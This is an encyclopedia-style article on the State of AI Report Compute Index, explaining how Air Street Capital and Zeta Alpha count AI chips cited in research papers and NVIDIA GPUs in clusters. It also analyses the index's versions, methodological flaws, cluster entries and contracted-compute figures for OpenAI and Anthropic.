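# The State of AI Report Compute Index: Counting AI Chips in Research Papers and GPU Clusters

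## What the Compute Index is and who makes it

The State of AI Report Compute Index is a set of public charts that track the chips used for artificial intelligence. One group of charts counts how often AI research papers name particular chips, including those from NVIDIA, Google, AMD, Huawei and Apple. A second group counts the NVIDIA chips that companies and governments hold in large clusters. Since 2026, another chart has shown how much computing capacity the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted for. The venture capital firm Air Street Capital publishes the index alongside its annual State of AI Report, with paper counts from the search company Zeta Alpha.

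### Chips, clusters and computing power

Training and running an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. An accelerator is a chip that speeds up this arithmetic by doing many multiplications at once. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 180 accelerators, including graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). GPUs were first made to draw images on a screen, and the ones AI researchers name most often are NVIDIA's. TPUs are Google's own accelerators. The paper counts also include two broader categories: application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are designed for one kind of task, and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. A cluster is many accelerators networked to work on one job.

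NVIDIA replaces its data-centre GPUs every few years, and much of the index tracks these changes. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia In The Hot Seat* notes that Volta (V100, 2017) was the first generation to include circuits made specifically for AI. Ampere (A100) followed in 2020, then Hopper (H100, H200 and GH200) and Blackwell (B200, B300, GB200 and GB300). Products whose names begin with G combine the GPU with Grace, NVIDIA's general-purpose processor. Many researchers use cheaper consumer cards such as the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090. The paper counts include these cards, while the cluster counts cover only data-centre GPUs.

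AI developers want more computing power because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and because answering users also takes computation. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has said that "the most benefits will go to whoever has the biggest computer". By May 2026, the world's AI computing power equalled about 20 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to add to it.

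Governments now treat the same hardware as a strategic asset. Air Street Press (2025), the firm's newsletter, described a partnership of about $1 billion between the US Department of Energy and AMD to build two supercomputers, and interpreted it as evidence that the US government considers computing capacity a matter of sovereignty. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) counted about $138 billion in pledges across selected national AI programmes. Some programmes had begun to deliver capacity, while others were still choosing suppliers.

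### From two slides to a standing index

*State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2022) published the first figures on 11 October 2022, using an analysis by Zeta Alpha to compare the chips that AI papers cite. Papers used NVIDIA's GPUs 78 times as often as Google's TPUs, and 90 times as often as the chips of five startups combined (Graphcore, Habana, Cerebras, SambaNova and Cambricon). They used NVIDIA's GPUs 23 times as often as FPGAs and 131 times as often as ASICs. TPUs are ASICs, but the ASIC count was smaller than the TPU count, so the ASIC category must have excluded TPUs.

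Kahn (2022), in the Fortune article *Big tech has not monopolized big A.I. models, but Nvidia dominates A.I*, repeated the 78 but gave 98 for the startups. The slide has 90, which is the figure to cite. Kahn also reported that Nathan Benaich, who founded Air Street, attributed the gap less to the hardware than to CUDA, the NVIDIA programming interface around which developers had already built their software.

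The ratios compare numbers of papers. In a web summary added later to Benaich and Hogarth's *State of AI Report 2022* (2022), the publisher cautions that the analysis does not directly measure chips shipped, capacity installed or revenue.

The other half of the index began a few slides later, as a ranking of clusters by their current A100s and future H100s. Meta came first, and its Research SuperCluster, with 16,000 GPUs, still heads the A100 list in 2026. The slide listed corporate machines belonging to Meta, Tesla, NVIDIA and Stability AI alongside public ones such as Leonardo in Italy and Perlmutter in the United States. Hogarth and Benaich argued in its title that companies were building bigger machines than national supercomputers. They took the numbers from company blogs, trade publications and the documentation of supercomputing centres, and marked the figure for Spain's MareNostrum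 as an estimate. Air Street still compiles the cluster charts in much the same way.

On 4 December 2022, Air Street Press (2022) turned the slides into a standing web page. Air Street promised to track and rank "all public and private AI supercomputers" and to add live data later, and it asked readers for tips. beSpacific's *State of AI Report Compute Index* reproduces an early introduction to the page, which called the index a "temperature check" on the rate of AI progress. Air Street now describes the index more modestly, as showing how AI infrastructure is evolving.

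### What each version added

Version 2 came out with the web page in December 2022. Zeta Alpha's blog post on the update, *State of AI Report*, explains that the new version added NVIDIA's H100, which was new, and Huawei's Ascend 910, which had become more attractive to Chinese laboratories once the United States restricted their access to NVIDIA's best chips. Zeta Alpha also published paper counts that readers can use to recompute the October ratios: more than 21,000 for NVIDIA, 257 for TPUs and 172 for the five startups. The ratio of NVIDIA papers to TPU papers is about 82 to one, close to the original 78, but the ratio to startup papers is more than 120 to one, up from 90 two months before. All of these ratios are imprecise, especially the startup one, which would change a great deal with a few dozen more or fewer startup papers.

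In October 2023 Air Street published a chart of disclosed H100 clusters, with owners ranging from Google to the translation company DeepL. Air Street Press (2024) released version 3 early the next year, with final paper counts for 2023 and Mark Zuckerberg's statement that Meta would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. The index did not yet have a consistent way to separate plans like Meta's from GPUs already running.

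Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* gave the final count for 2024. By then the comparison included Apple, AMD and a sixth startup, Groq. Version 4, described in Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* (2025), added research topics. Air Street used the language model GPT-4o-mini to assign topics to 6,356 papers from the first five months of 2025, then looked for topics in which particular chips were unusually common. For example, Jetson, NVIDIA's line of small low-power computers, was strongly overrepresented in robotics papers. Version 4 also added several clusters, including JUPITER in Germany and Shaheen III in Saudi Arabia.

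Air Street seems to have released versions 5 and 6 without separate announcements. It mentions version 6 in the notes to version 7, where it says the paper counts carried over unchanged.

Version 7, in mid-2026, changed the index more than any earlier update. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) introduced two charts for Blackwell, one for standalone GPUs and one for those joined to Grace processors. Air Street wrote that "A GPU order is not a cluster", and the charts now show that distinction by labeling GPUs as deployed (running), installing (being put in) or announced (only promised). The update also added a chart of contracted compute, measured in gigawatts because AI developers now often announce their agreements in that unit.

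State of AI Report's *Compute Index* was last refreshed in autumn 2026, but its charts don't all run to the same date. It gives these cutoffs:

| Chart | What it counts | Data run to |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by maker, NVIDIA chips, startup chips (three charts) | AI papers that cite the chip | 1 September 2026, with a projection for the rest of the year |
| A100 and Hopper (two charts) | Deployed GPUs by operator | 1 October 2026 |
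| Blackwell and Grace-Blackwell (two charts) | GPUs by status | 1 October 2026 |
| Frontier-lab contracted compute | Gigawatts, by chip vendor | 1 October 2026 |
| Research topics by chip | Difference from the average across all papers | 1 June 2025 |

The annual reports also have their own compute slides, whose figures don't always come from the index. For example, *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) used the Stargate project's proposed 10 gigawatts to distinguish announced from operating capacity, months before the index adopted labels for that distinction. A computing power figure attributed to "the State of AI Report" may therefore come from either the index or that year's slides.

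### Who supplies the figures

Different companies make the two halves of the index. Zeta Alpha maintains a searchable collection of AI papers and counts those that name a tracked chip. Readers can look up the papers behind a count on its platform. Air Street publishes the results and writes the commentary.

State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* lists the public sources behind the cluster entries, which vary considerably in quality. The count for JUPITER is based on EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, and the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. The count for Colossus 2, a far larger machine belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is based mainly on a post by Musk on X. Air Street treats published national figures as exact and figures for large companies as best available estimates or announced commitments.

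A small team produces the *State of AI Report*. Benaich wrote it with Ian Hogarth until 2022 and has been sole author since, with help from Air Street staff. For the 2026 edition, the firm advertised for one research assistant to do about 30 days of paid work, including fact-checking. These details come from Benaich's reference page for the report, which he provides for language models to read. The page is a poor guide to the index itself because it covers the GPU clusters but not the paper counts, and mentions "chip access policies", for which the index has no chart.

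### The publisher's interests

Air Street makes its money by investing $500,000 to $10 million at a time in AI companies, including those that make developer tools and infrastructure. Some of the companies it invests in buy or build the kind of capacity that the index counts. One of them, Poolside, announced a 2-gigawatt campus in West Texas that would house tens of thousands of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs. Poolside's partner there is CoreWeave, a cloud company whose clusters Air Street charts. The index's October 2026 source list has no entry for the campus, so the campus does not add to the totals.

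The firm also has a tie to NVIDIA. On 18 September 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced it would invest £2 billion in the British AI startup market in collaboration with five venture firms: Accel, Air Street, Balderton, Hoxton Ventures and Phoenix Court. The £2 billion is NVIDIA's commitment, though the November 2025 issue of Air Street's newsletter described a partnership "to supercharge the UK's AI ecosystem with £2B", which could be read as a joint fund of that size. In Air Street Press' *It is time to swing big*, Benaich welcomed the arrangement and called NVIDIA the defining company of the AI era, but gave no terms for Air Street's part. A reader asked in the comments whether the firm would invest NVIDIA's capital on its behalf, which neither company made clear in its announcement.

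Benaich maintains that no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors the report, and a partnership in startup investment does not contradict that. The timing also counts against the simplest suspicion of bias, because the slides of October 2022, three years before the partnership, already put NVIDIA far ahead and counted only NVIDIA's GPUs in clusters. A separate company also supplies the paper counts. Air Street's interests could have more influence on the report's scope and tone. The cluster charts don't show how many TPUs Google runs or how many AMD accelerators anyone has installed, and NVIDIA's newsroom is among the sources for the entries. The commentary can read like investment advice. In its post on the 2024 count, Air Street calculated that the $6 billion invested in rival chip companies since 2016 was worth $31 billion, and would have been worth $120 billion in NVIDIA shares.

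### Access and licence

Anyone can view the charts on the State of AI Report website, and since version 7 users can also download, share and embed each one. The annual report has a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which lets others copy and adapt it, including for profit, if they credit the source. Benaich states no separate licence for the index. He lets users, including commercial ones, train and evaluate language models on the website's content, but this permission is narrower than a general licence to republish the data. Anyone planning to build a product on the counts would do well to ask Air Street first, and also Zeta Alpha about the paper counts. Because Air Street updates the charts at the same web address, a citation should also give the chart's cutoff date.

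## Counting chips in research papers

AI researchers often name the hardware they used in their papers, for example "we trained for two days on eight A100s". Software can count these mentions across far more papers than anyone could read, but the result depends on choices that Zeta Alpha and Air Street have only partly described.

### How the count works

State of AI Report's chart notes describe Zeta Alpha's collection as "open source AI papers", which presumably means papers that anyone can read, whether or not they come with open-source code. *A New Neural Search and Insights Platform*, by Fadaee, Gureenkova and colleagues, describes Zeta Alpha's platform as a combination of keyword search, which finds exact words, and neural retrieval, which finds text with a similar meaning. A count of product names would most naturally use keywords, but the chart notes don't specify the search terms,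 the number of papers in the collection, or whether a preprint and its later conference version count as one paper or two. State of AI Report lists its evidence for individual clusters but names only Zeta Alpha as the source for the paper counts.

The fullest list of tracked chips dates from the final count for 2024. Air Street Press lists NVIDIA's 2080, RTX 3090, 4090, K80, P100, V100, A100, H100, Titan and Jetson, and AMD's MI250, MI300 and MI300X. By 2026 the NVIDIA figures also covered the H200, the RTX 50 series and Blackwell, which Zeta Alpha tracks under the names B100, B200 and B300. Air Street doesn't specify whether a paper that names the GB200 counts as a Blackwell paper. NVIDIA's T4 and RTX A6000, both common in university laboratories, are not on the 2024 list, so a paper that names only one of these may not count.

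In its December 2022 post, Zeta Alpha said it had also filtered out GitHub documentation and Hugging Face resources, which accompany software and models. Without this filter, a software manual that lists supported GPUs could count as research. Air Street's later posts don't mention the filter.

It is less clear what a paper must say about a chip to be counted. The chart notes refer to papers that "cite the use" of a chip, whereas State of AI Report's web summary of the 2022 analysis refers to "mentions or use". A paper on chip design might compare its results with published H100 figures without running anything on an H100. Some chip names also have other meanings. M4, for example, is both an Apple chip and a forecasting competition whose dataset appears in many papers on time series. A careful search would exclude these cases, and readers can check whether they were excluded by opening a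 sample of the papers on Zeta Alpha's platform.

Air Street then adds up the counts by vendor or category. The "Big 6 Startups" category is loose, since it includes Habana, which Intel owns, and Graphcore, which SoftBank bought in 2024. It also still includes Groq, which NVIDIA acquired in December 2025, according to Air Street Press.

Air Street publishes a projection for the current year. Its mid-2026 figures combine actual counts up to 1 June with an estimate for the remaining months that adjusts for expected publication volume. Air Street hasn't published the formula, but the usual method is to divide the count so far by the share of a year's papers that normally appear by that date. Suppose Zeta Alpha had counted 20,000 papers by 1 June. If 40% of papers normally appear by then, the projection is 50,000. If the true share is 36%, the projection should be about 55,600, or 11% more. That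 difference is about as large as the 10.7% growth that Air Street projects for 2026.

Air Street compares the 2026 projection with "final normalized" counts for 2025 but does not define the normalisation. Some projections have been based on much less data. When Air Street Press published the final 2023 counts early in 2024, it used about a month of data to extend the charts to the end of 2024.

### The yearly figures

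The table below gives the published counts. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from other published totals or growth rates, and a dash means Air Street's posts give no figure. The 2022 figures are projections from a count that ran to 4 December.

| Year | NVIDIA | Google TPU | Startups | Apple | AMD | Huawei Ascend 910 | All tracked chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over 21,000 | 257 | 172 (five) | – | – | – | – |
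| 2023 | over 29,000 | 167 | 243 (five) | – | – | – | about 31,000* |
| 2024 | 44,389 | 1,702 | 586 (six) | 604 | 264 | 87* | nearly 49,000 |
| 2025 | about 40,300* | – | 695 (six), projected in June 2025 | 741 | 251 | 137 | about 44,600* |
| 2026, projected in mid-year | 44,715 | – | 655* (six) | 998 | 472 | 213 | 49,339 |

The live charts now use counts up to 1 September 2026, so their values for that year may differ from the last row.

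Air Street also counts ASICs and FPGAs, and found FPGAs in 740 papers in 2022 and 823 in 2023. Its mid-2026 post reported a 7% decline for TPUs but gave no count. NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Huawei and the startups together account for 47,053 of the 49,339, which leaves 2,286 for TPUs, FPGAs and ASICs combined.

The total count rose 58% in 2024, but this doesn't necessarily mean that more researchers were using accelerators. The count would also rise if researchers published more AI papers, if more authors named their hardware, or if Zeta Alpha added sources to its collection. Dividing each count by the number of papers searched would help separate these causes, but Air Street doesn't publish that number. Comparisons between chips in the same year are safer, because changes to the collection are likely to affect most chips similarly.

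### The shift within NVIDIA's range

NVIDIA's lead has held nearly steady since 2022, but the mix of NVIDIA chips named in papers has changed a great deal. The V100 was the most common in 2022, when the A100 and the RTX 3090 each appeared in about half as many papers. The A100 overtook it in 2023 and has stayed in first place. Air Street Press's mid-2026 projection puts the A100 at 15,327 papers, almost unchanged from 2025, and the H100 and H200 together at 9,823, more than double the year before. Blackwell is at 902, about four and a half times its 2025 count.

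Older chips are declining in the same projection, with the V100 down 34%, the RTX 3090 down 23% and the P100 down 36%. The count for the RTX 4090, a card NVIDIA sells to gamers, is still growing and stands at 6,557, more than all the non-NVIDIA chips in the index combined.

The RTX 4090's position also shows how little the count reflects the amount of computing. A paper based on one gaming card adds as much as a paper based on thousands of H100s. The count doesn't separate training from inference (running a finished model) either. Air Street attributes Apple's rise to people running models on their own Macs, and thinks it has little to do with training frontier models. The figures are therefore most useful for studying what ordinary researchers have access to, and can't show how much computing power each generation of chips supplies.

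### What the 91% is a share of

Air Street's best-known figure is the title of its post on the final 2024 count, "91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024". In the body of the post, Air Street more accurately describes the 91% as a share of "all AI research paper chip usage". The 44,389 NVIDIA papers are 91% of about 48,800, which matches the "nearly 49,000" papers that Air Street later reported as naming any tracked accelerator. That total excludes AI papers that name no tracked chip, including purely theoretical ones.

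The share of all AI papers that name an NVIDIA chip must therefore be lower, but the published data are not enough to calculate it. If half of all AI papers named a tracked chip, for example, the NVIDIA share would be about 45%. It is accurate to say that NVIDIA made up about 91% of the tracked total in 2024. The projection for 2026 also gives NVIDIA about 91% of the tracked total (44,715 of 49,339).

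Air Street made a similar mistake with the 2023 figures. Air Street Press wrote that the H100 was "used in only 0.55% of all AI research papers (160 in total)". But 160 is 0.55% of the roughly 29,000 papers that named an NVIDIA chip, not of all AI papers. In the June 2025 update, Air Street Press gave the startups' share as 1.6% of papers mentioning "any startup challenger AI accelerator", but startups would make up 100% of those. The 1.6% is the 695 papers mentioning startups' chips divided by the projected total of 43,300 for all tracked chips.

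A second problem is that one paper can name several chips. Suppose there are three papers. One names the A100, another names the A100 and the H100, and the third names the H100 and a TPU. All three name an NVIDIA chip, so NVIDIA's share of papers is 100%. If Zeta Alpha counts papers separately for each vendor and adds the results, NVIDIA has three and Google has one, so NVIDIA's share is 75%. If it counts every chip mention, NVIDIA has four out of five, or 80%.

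Air Street's wording doesn't show which method it uses. It wrote of "papers" in its posts on 2022, 2023 and 2024, and of both "papers" and "mentions" in June 2025. In mid-2026 it called the total "chip-citation counts", while the notes to the live charts still refer to the number of papers. "Chip citations" is a safer description of the 49,339 than "papers", because one paper may count more than once. This overlap can't explain NVIDIA's large lead and probably has little effect on it, but it could easily account for a change of a few percentage points in NVIDIA's share.

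### The TPU jump

The count for Google's TPUs fell from 257 in 2022 to 167 in 2023, then rose to 1,702 in 2024. Air Street Press reported the tenfold increase as growth of almost 1,000% and did not explain it. NVIDIA's count rose by about half over the same year. There were about 82 NVIDIA papers for every TPU paper in 2022, 174 in 2023 and 26 in 2024.

The timing of the jump suggests that Zeta Alpha changed how it counted. Air Street saw signs of a big year for TPUs in the first 2024 data, so the increase seems to have begun around the turn of the year. The count has since fallen slightly, with Air Street projecting a small drop in 2025 and a further 7% in 2026. Adding search terms or sources would easily explain a sudden rise followed by a plateau. A surge in actual use is also possible, but it would have had to start abruptly and then stop. Until Air Street explains the jump, it is better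 not to compare TPU figures from before 2024 with later ones.

### Startup chips

The startup series has a break in the same year because Air Street added Groq, so part of the rise from 243 papers to 586 comes from counting six companies instead of five. The numbers are small enough that the ranking can change easily. Graphcore led in 2022, and Cerebras led in 2023 and 2024. In the 2026 projection, Groq has 264 papers, Cerebras 242, SambaNova 52, Graphcore 40, Cambricon 33 and Habana 24.

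Air Street noted with both the 2023 counts and the June 2025 update that almost all papers using startup chips have authors from the startup itself. In 2026 it softened this to "often". Most of these papers are therefore not evidence that outside researchers chose the chip, and a startup could raise its count by publishing more of its own research without gaining any customers. The series would be much more informative if it separately counted papers with no authors from the startup, which Zeta Alpha could presumably identify from author affiliations.

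### Chips that authors don't name

Many papers don't name a chip, so Zeta Alpha can't count them. Air Street Press acknowledges that papers built on managed APIs, which let researchers use a model running on someone else's computers, often don't specify the hardware. In many cases the researchers don't know what it is. The count could therefore miss some vendors' chips more than others. For example, Google runs its own models on TPUs, so research that relies on those models uses TPUs without adding to the TPU count. Air Street also points out that the largest AI developers publish less of their best work.

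*AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common non-disclosure is. The researchers tried to find the training hardware of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. For each model, they searched the Hugging Face description, the code on GitHub and any linked paper. Their software first looked for strong signals, such as references to NVIDIA's CUDA, and passed weaker evidence to a language model to judge.

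They found signals of NVIDIA hardware in 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%. More than 40% of the models had no recoverable signal for any chip, so NVIDIA's share among models with a signal must be at least two-thirds. The index's 91% likewise excludes cases where the chip was undisclosed.

Ríos and colleagues sampled models rather than papers, so their 40% can't be used to correct the index. Popular models may differ from typical research, and the audit relies partly on Hugging Face and GitHub pages, a type of source that Zeta Alpha excluded. The audit also uses references to CUDA in code, which show that a model can run on NVIDIA's chips but are weaker evidence of which chips trained it. It didn't track Cerebras or SambaNova, both of which have trained public models on their own hardware.

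Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory in the audit whose training documents disclosed using Huawei's Ascend chips. News reports have linked DeepSeek to Ascend training, but DeepSeek has not disclosed this in its model descriptions or technical reports. Such gaps in disclosure probably affect the paper count as well, so the projected count of 213 Ascend 910 papers in 2026 could leave out some of the most important work on Huawei's chips.

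### Research topics by chip

The June 2025 topic analysis compares what researchers do with each chip. GPT-4o-mini labelled 6,356 papers by topic. For each chip, Air Street took the share of papers on a given topic and subtracted that topic's share across all the papers. It kept only combinations of chip and topic with at least three papers and left out differences of less than one percentage point.

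The share of AMD MI300 papers that were about large language models was 42.53 percentage points higher than the share among all papers, the largest difference that Air Street Press reported. If 30% of all the papers were about language models, for example, then about 73% of the MI300 papers were. Jetson papers were 19.59 points above average in robotics, and H100 and H200 papers were 4.10 points below average in computer vision.

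The two decimal places suggest more precision than the data can support. Air Street doesn't give the number of papers for each chip, but AMD chips made up about 0.6% of the tracked total in 2025, and the same share of 6,356 papers would be roughly 36. Even if all 36 named the MI300, each paper would move a topic's share by almost three percentage points. The MI300's excess of 8.38 points in quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory) would then come from about three papers. A few wrong labels from GPT-4o-mini could erase that excess, and Air Street hasn't published a check of the labels against human judgement.

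The excess in language models would be about 15 papers, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Results for common chips are more reliable. By the same method, the H100 and H200 would together have more than 600 papers, so a single paper would barely change their results.

The three-paper minimum also makes rare chips look more specialised than they may be, because they appear mainly under the topics where they are unusually common. If no MI300 paper was about robotics, for example, the chart leaves out that combination, although it would be a clear case of underuse.

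The size of the dataset is hard to reconcile with the yearly figures. In the same post, Air Street projected 43,300 papers for 2025. If the 6,356 papers in the dataset were all those published up to 1 June, researchers would have had to publish more than four times as many per month for the rest of the year. Double counting could explain part of the gap, but it would explain all of it only if the average paper named nearly three tracked chips, which seems too many. More likely, the topic analysis covered only some of the papers, and Air Street hasn't explained how it selected them.

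## Counting GPUs in clusters

The cluster charts show the number of GPUs, whereas the paper counts are based on which chips researchers name. Each total is the sum of at most a few dozen entries, so a reader can check them one by one.

### The counting rules

The four GPU charts cover only NVIDIA's data-centre products. Air Street also leaves out Grace-Blackwell parts bound for China.

Air Street charts each GPU under the party that owns or operates it. Rented GPUs are left out of the renter's count so that no GPU appears twice. For example, Anthropic has leased SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 since May 2026, but the GPUs there still count as SpaceXAI's. The drug company Roche has a bar for the 2,176 Blackwell GPUs on its own premises, which excludes the cloud GPUs that bring its total to over 3,500. The charts show who holds the hardware, which can differ greatly from who uses it. Use can also change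 quickly, since either side can end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026).

The three status labels depend on what the owner has confirmed. The index lists the cloud company Nscale's 12,600 GPUs in Portugal as deployed because Nscale's filing describes the site as online and earning revenue. Oracle reported delivering 131,000 GPUs in one quarter to Stargate Abilene, a Texas site it is equipping for OpenAI. The index labels these as installing, since a delivered GPU may not be running yet. If a deadline passes without news, the cluster keeps its old label. An upgrade to Spain's MareNostrum 5 was due in the first half of 2026 and is still listed as announced, so the announced total may include some GPUs that are already running.

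Air Street doesn't estimate counts that companies keep secret. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent out standalone Blackwell GPUs without saying how many they have, so the totals exclude these GPUs.

NVIDIA sells much of its Blackwell output in a rack called the NVL72, which Air Street counts as 72 GPUs. Air Street describes this as counting "GPU dies", but a die is a single piece of silicon and each Blackwell GPU contains two, so the rack has 144 dies. Anyone who reads Air Street's figures as die counts will therefore get half the true number of GPUs. Product names can also cause miscounts. A GB200 superchip combines one Grace processor with two GPUs, so 1,000 superchips contain 2,000 GPUs, whereas a GH200 has only one GPU. A company that announces a number of "GB200s" may mean superchips or GPUs, so it is worth checking.

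### An exact entry and an estimate

The index lists JUPITER, the German supercomputer, at 23,536 GH200s, and public documents confirm the number in two ways. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* gives the machine 4,801,344 "cores", which include both the Grace processor cores and the units inside the GPUs. Slides from RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th Application Seminar* (2025) show 72 processor cores and 132 GPU units in each GH200, and dividing the total by 204 gives exactly 23,536. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputers, gets the same result from the design's 5,884 nodes with four GH200s each. Air Street's June 2025 edition rounded the figure to 24,000, and Helmholtz's *JUPITER is Europe's fastest supercomputer* similarly gives "around 24,000".

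Air Street lists Tesla's Cortex cluster in Texas at about 66,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that converts other chips into the number of H100s with the same peak performance. Data Center Dynamics' *Tesla's 50,000 GPU Cortex supercomputer went live in Q4 2024* covers the first 50,000 H100s. Tesla reported in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that it had added 16,000 H200s, for a total of 67,000 H100-equivalents. Air Street's figure matches the sum of 50,000 and 16,000, so it is probably a count of physical GPUs mislabeled as H100-equivalents.

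That discrepancy is small, but the entry is also out of date. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists Cortex at more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and adds a second cluster, Cortex 2, at more than 130,000, including capacity that Tesla still expected to install. Air Street can't just substitute these numbers, because Tesla doesn't name the chips, and any Blackwell GPUs among them would belong on another chart. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) is even harder to use because it gives the size of both clusters only in megawatts.

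### The totals

Air Street Press published totals for 1 July 2026. The October figures below are sums of the entries in the State of AI Report's source list.

| Chart | Deployed, July | Installing, July | Announced, July | Deployed, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 41,208 | – | – | 43,784 |
| Hopper | 460,904 | 1,328 | – | 484,984 |
| Standalone Blackwell | 20,024 | – | at least 50,000 | about 43,900 |
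| Grace-Blackwell | 100,128 | 308,640 | 1.66 million | at least 589,000 |

The October figure for Grace-Blackwell is a minimum because several entries, such as the 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1, have no status label. In July, just under 5% of the Grace-Blackwell GPUs were deployed and about 80% were only announced.

A total can rise because GPUs that were already installed are added to the list. The A100 total rose by 2,576 between July and October, although Air Street notes that nobody is building new A100 clusters. The increase matches the addition of about 2,000 GPUs at the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank, running since September 2023, and 576 in the Swiss supercomputer Alps. The same seems to have happened with Hopper, whose total grew by about 24,000 even though the only entry with a stated start date after June is Taiwan's Nano4, with 1,760 GPUs.

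The standalone Blackwell total more than doubled, partly through real growth, such as the opening of Armenia's 6,144-GPU Firebird cluster in August. But the additions also include 4,000 GPUs in Israel that the cloud company Nebius had launched the previous October. A safer way to measure growth over a quarter is to compare clusters that appear in both editions and look up the start dates of the rest.

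A few companies account for most of the GPUs in the Hopper chart. Colossus 1 has 200,000 of the 484,984 GPUs, followed by Tesla's Cortex, Meta's two clusters (49,152), a CoreWeave cluster (42,000) and the cloud provider Voltage Park (24,000). Together, these make up 79% of the total. National and academic supercomputers have about 64,000 GPUs, or 13%, and more than a third of those are in JUPITER.

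The best-documented entries are therefore a small part of the total. A 10% error in the estimate for Colossus 1 would be 20,000 GPUs, nearly as many as JUPITER has, so the Hopper total should be stated no more precisely than "about 485,000."

### How one entry can move a total

In July, Air Street Press reported that roughly 110,000 GPUs were being installed at Colossus 2. By October, the State of AI Report listed 550,000 as deployed and another 440,000 as announced. The source is a 25 September post on X in which Musk wrote that "Colossus 2 is 110k GB200 and 440k GB300."

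Making this change to the July figures would multiply the deployed Grace-Blackwell total by 6.5 and raise the deployed share from just under 5% to more than 20%. In the October list, Colossus 2 accounts for more than three-quarters of deployed Grace-Blackwell GPUs, even if every unlabelled cluster is running.

Much of the apparent jump had already happened by July. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reconstructs the site's growth from satellite images, cooling equipment and SpaceX's stock market filing. It estimates that the first 110,000 GPUs were online by October 2025, 220,000 by April 2026 and about 440,000 by mid-June. Air Street's July figure may come from SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*, which found enough cooling on the site for roughly 110,000 GB200s in August 2025. If Epoch AI is right, only about 110,000 of the 440,000 GPUs that the index added between July and October were new, and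 the rest had been running for weeks or months.

Musk had a commercial reason to publicise progress that week. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (2026), Google had agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX and could cancel after a one-month grace period if SpaceX didn't deliver them by 30 September. Still, Epoch AI's estimate for June makes 550,000 by late September plausible.

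The counts of announced GPUs are less certain. Musk's schedule would bring Colossus 2 to 990,000 GPUs in November, whereas Epoch AI's August projection for February 2027 works out to only about 720,000. Press totals can also look inconsistent with the charts. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) gives a planned total of 1.44 million in its headline. That figure appears to include the 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and another 220,000 that Musk hoped to add in December. Air Street left out the 220,000 because the plan was conditional.

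One of Air Street Press's main findings in July was that deployed Grace-Blackwell GPUs had passed 100,000, partly because the French AI company Mistral's 13,800-GPU cluster had gone live. In October, State of AI Report listed the same cluster as being installed and noted that nobody had confirmed it was operating. Without that cluster, the July total would have been 86,328.

### Other errors to look for

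At least one entry has had the wrong chip. Air Street Press listed the Swedish supercomputer Berzelius at 752 H100s in June 2025, but the October 2026 list has 752 A100s. The only source for the newer entry is an earlier edition of the index, so a reader who needs the number would have to confirm it with Linköping University, which runs the machine. This barely affects the totals, but other entries could contain similar mistakes.

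A bigger problem is that some bars show a company's whole known fleet and others show only one or two clusters. Meta's 49,152 H100s are two clusters of 24,576 that its engineers described in a blog post. Zuckerberg forecast 350,000 by the end of 2024, a figure Air Street Press quoted in version 3. If Air Street charted that number, Meta would overtake SpaceXAI and the Hopper total would rise by 62%. Air Street has good reason to leave out an unconfirmed forecast, but the bar is far too low to use as an estimate of Meta's fleet.

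The Hopper chart also shows only one of CoreWeave's clusters. Air Street labels the bar "one cluster", but the label is easy to miss. Air Street's list of renters mentions an older arrangement in which the startup Inflection used 22,000 GPUs at CoreWeave, but these GPUs have no bar of their own. The charts can be used to rank disclosed clusters, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies.

Adding the charts together can count some GPUs twice. The largest example is South Korea's 260,000 announced GPUs, a national figure that covers both government and industry. The 7,656 B200s at the Korean company NHN Cloud are part of the national programme and also appear as deployed on the standalone Blackwell chart. The national figure also includes some RTX PRO 6000 cards, which are not Grace-Blackwell products.

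Entries also disappear. Air Street removed a reported plan for 36,000 GB200s at Aolani Cloud in Malaysia, explaining that the company's own later figures were inconsistent with a cluster that size. Stargate Norway, announced at 100,000 GPUs in July, has no entry under that name in October, with no explanation in the source list. It is a good idea to save a copy of the source list with any total taken from it.

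### Contracted compute

The chart shows OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements in gigawatts of electrical power (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). It includes only deals that the parties disclosed in gigawatts, and splits them between NVIDIA's chips and other chips. The table compares the July totals with the October deals in State of AI Report's chart notes.

| Developer and chips | July 2026 (GW) | October 2026 (GW) |
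|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: NVIDIA | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI: AMD | 6 | 6 |
| OpenAI: own design, with Broadcom | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI: Amazon Trainium | – | about 2 |
| OpenAI: Cerebras | – | 0.75 |
| **OpenAI total** | **26** | **28.75** |
| Anthropic: NVIDIA, through Microsoft and SpaceX | 1 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic: TPU, Trainium and AMD | 5 | 12 |
| **Anthropic total** | **6** | **13.3** |

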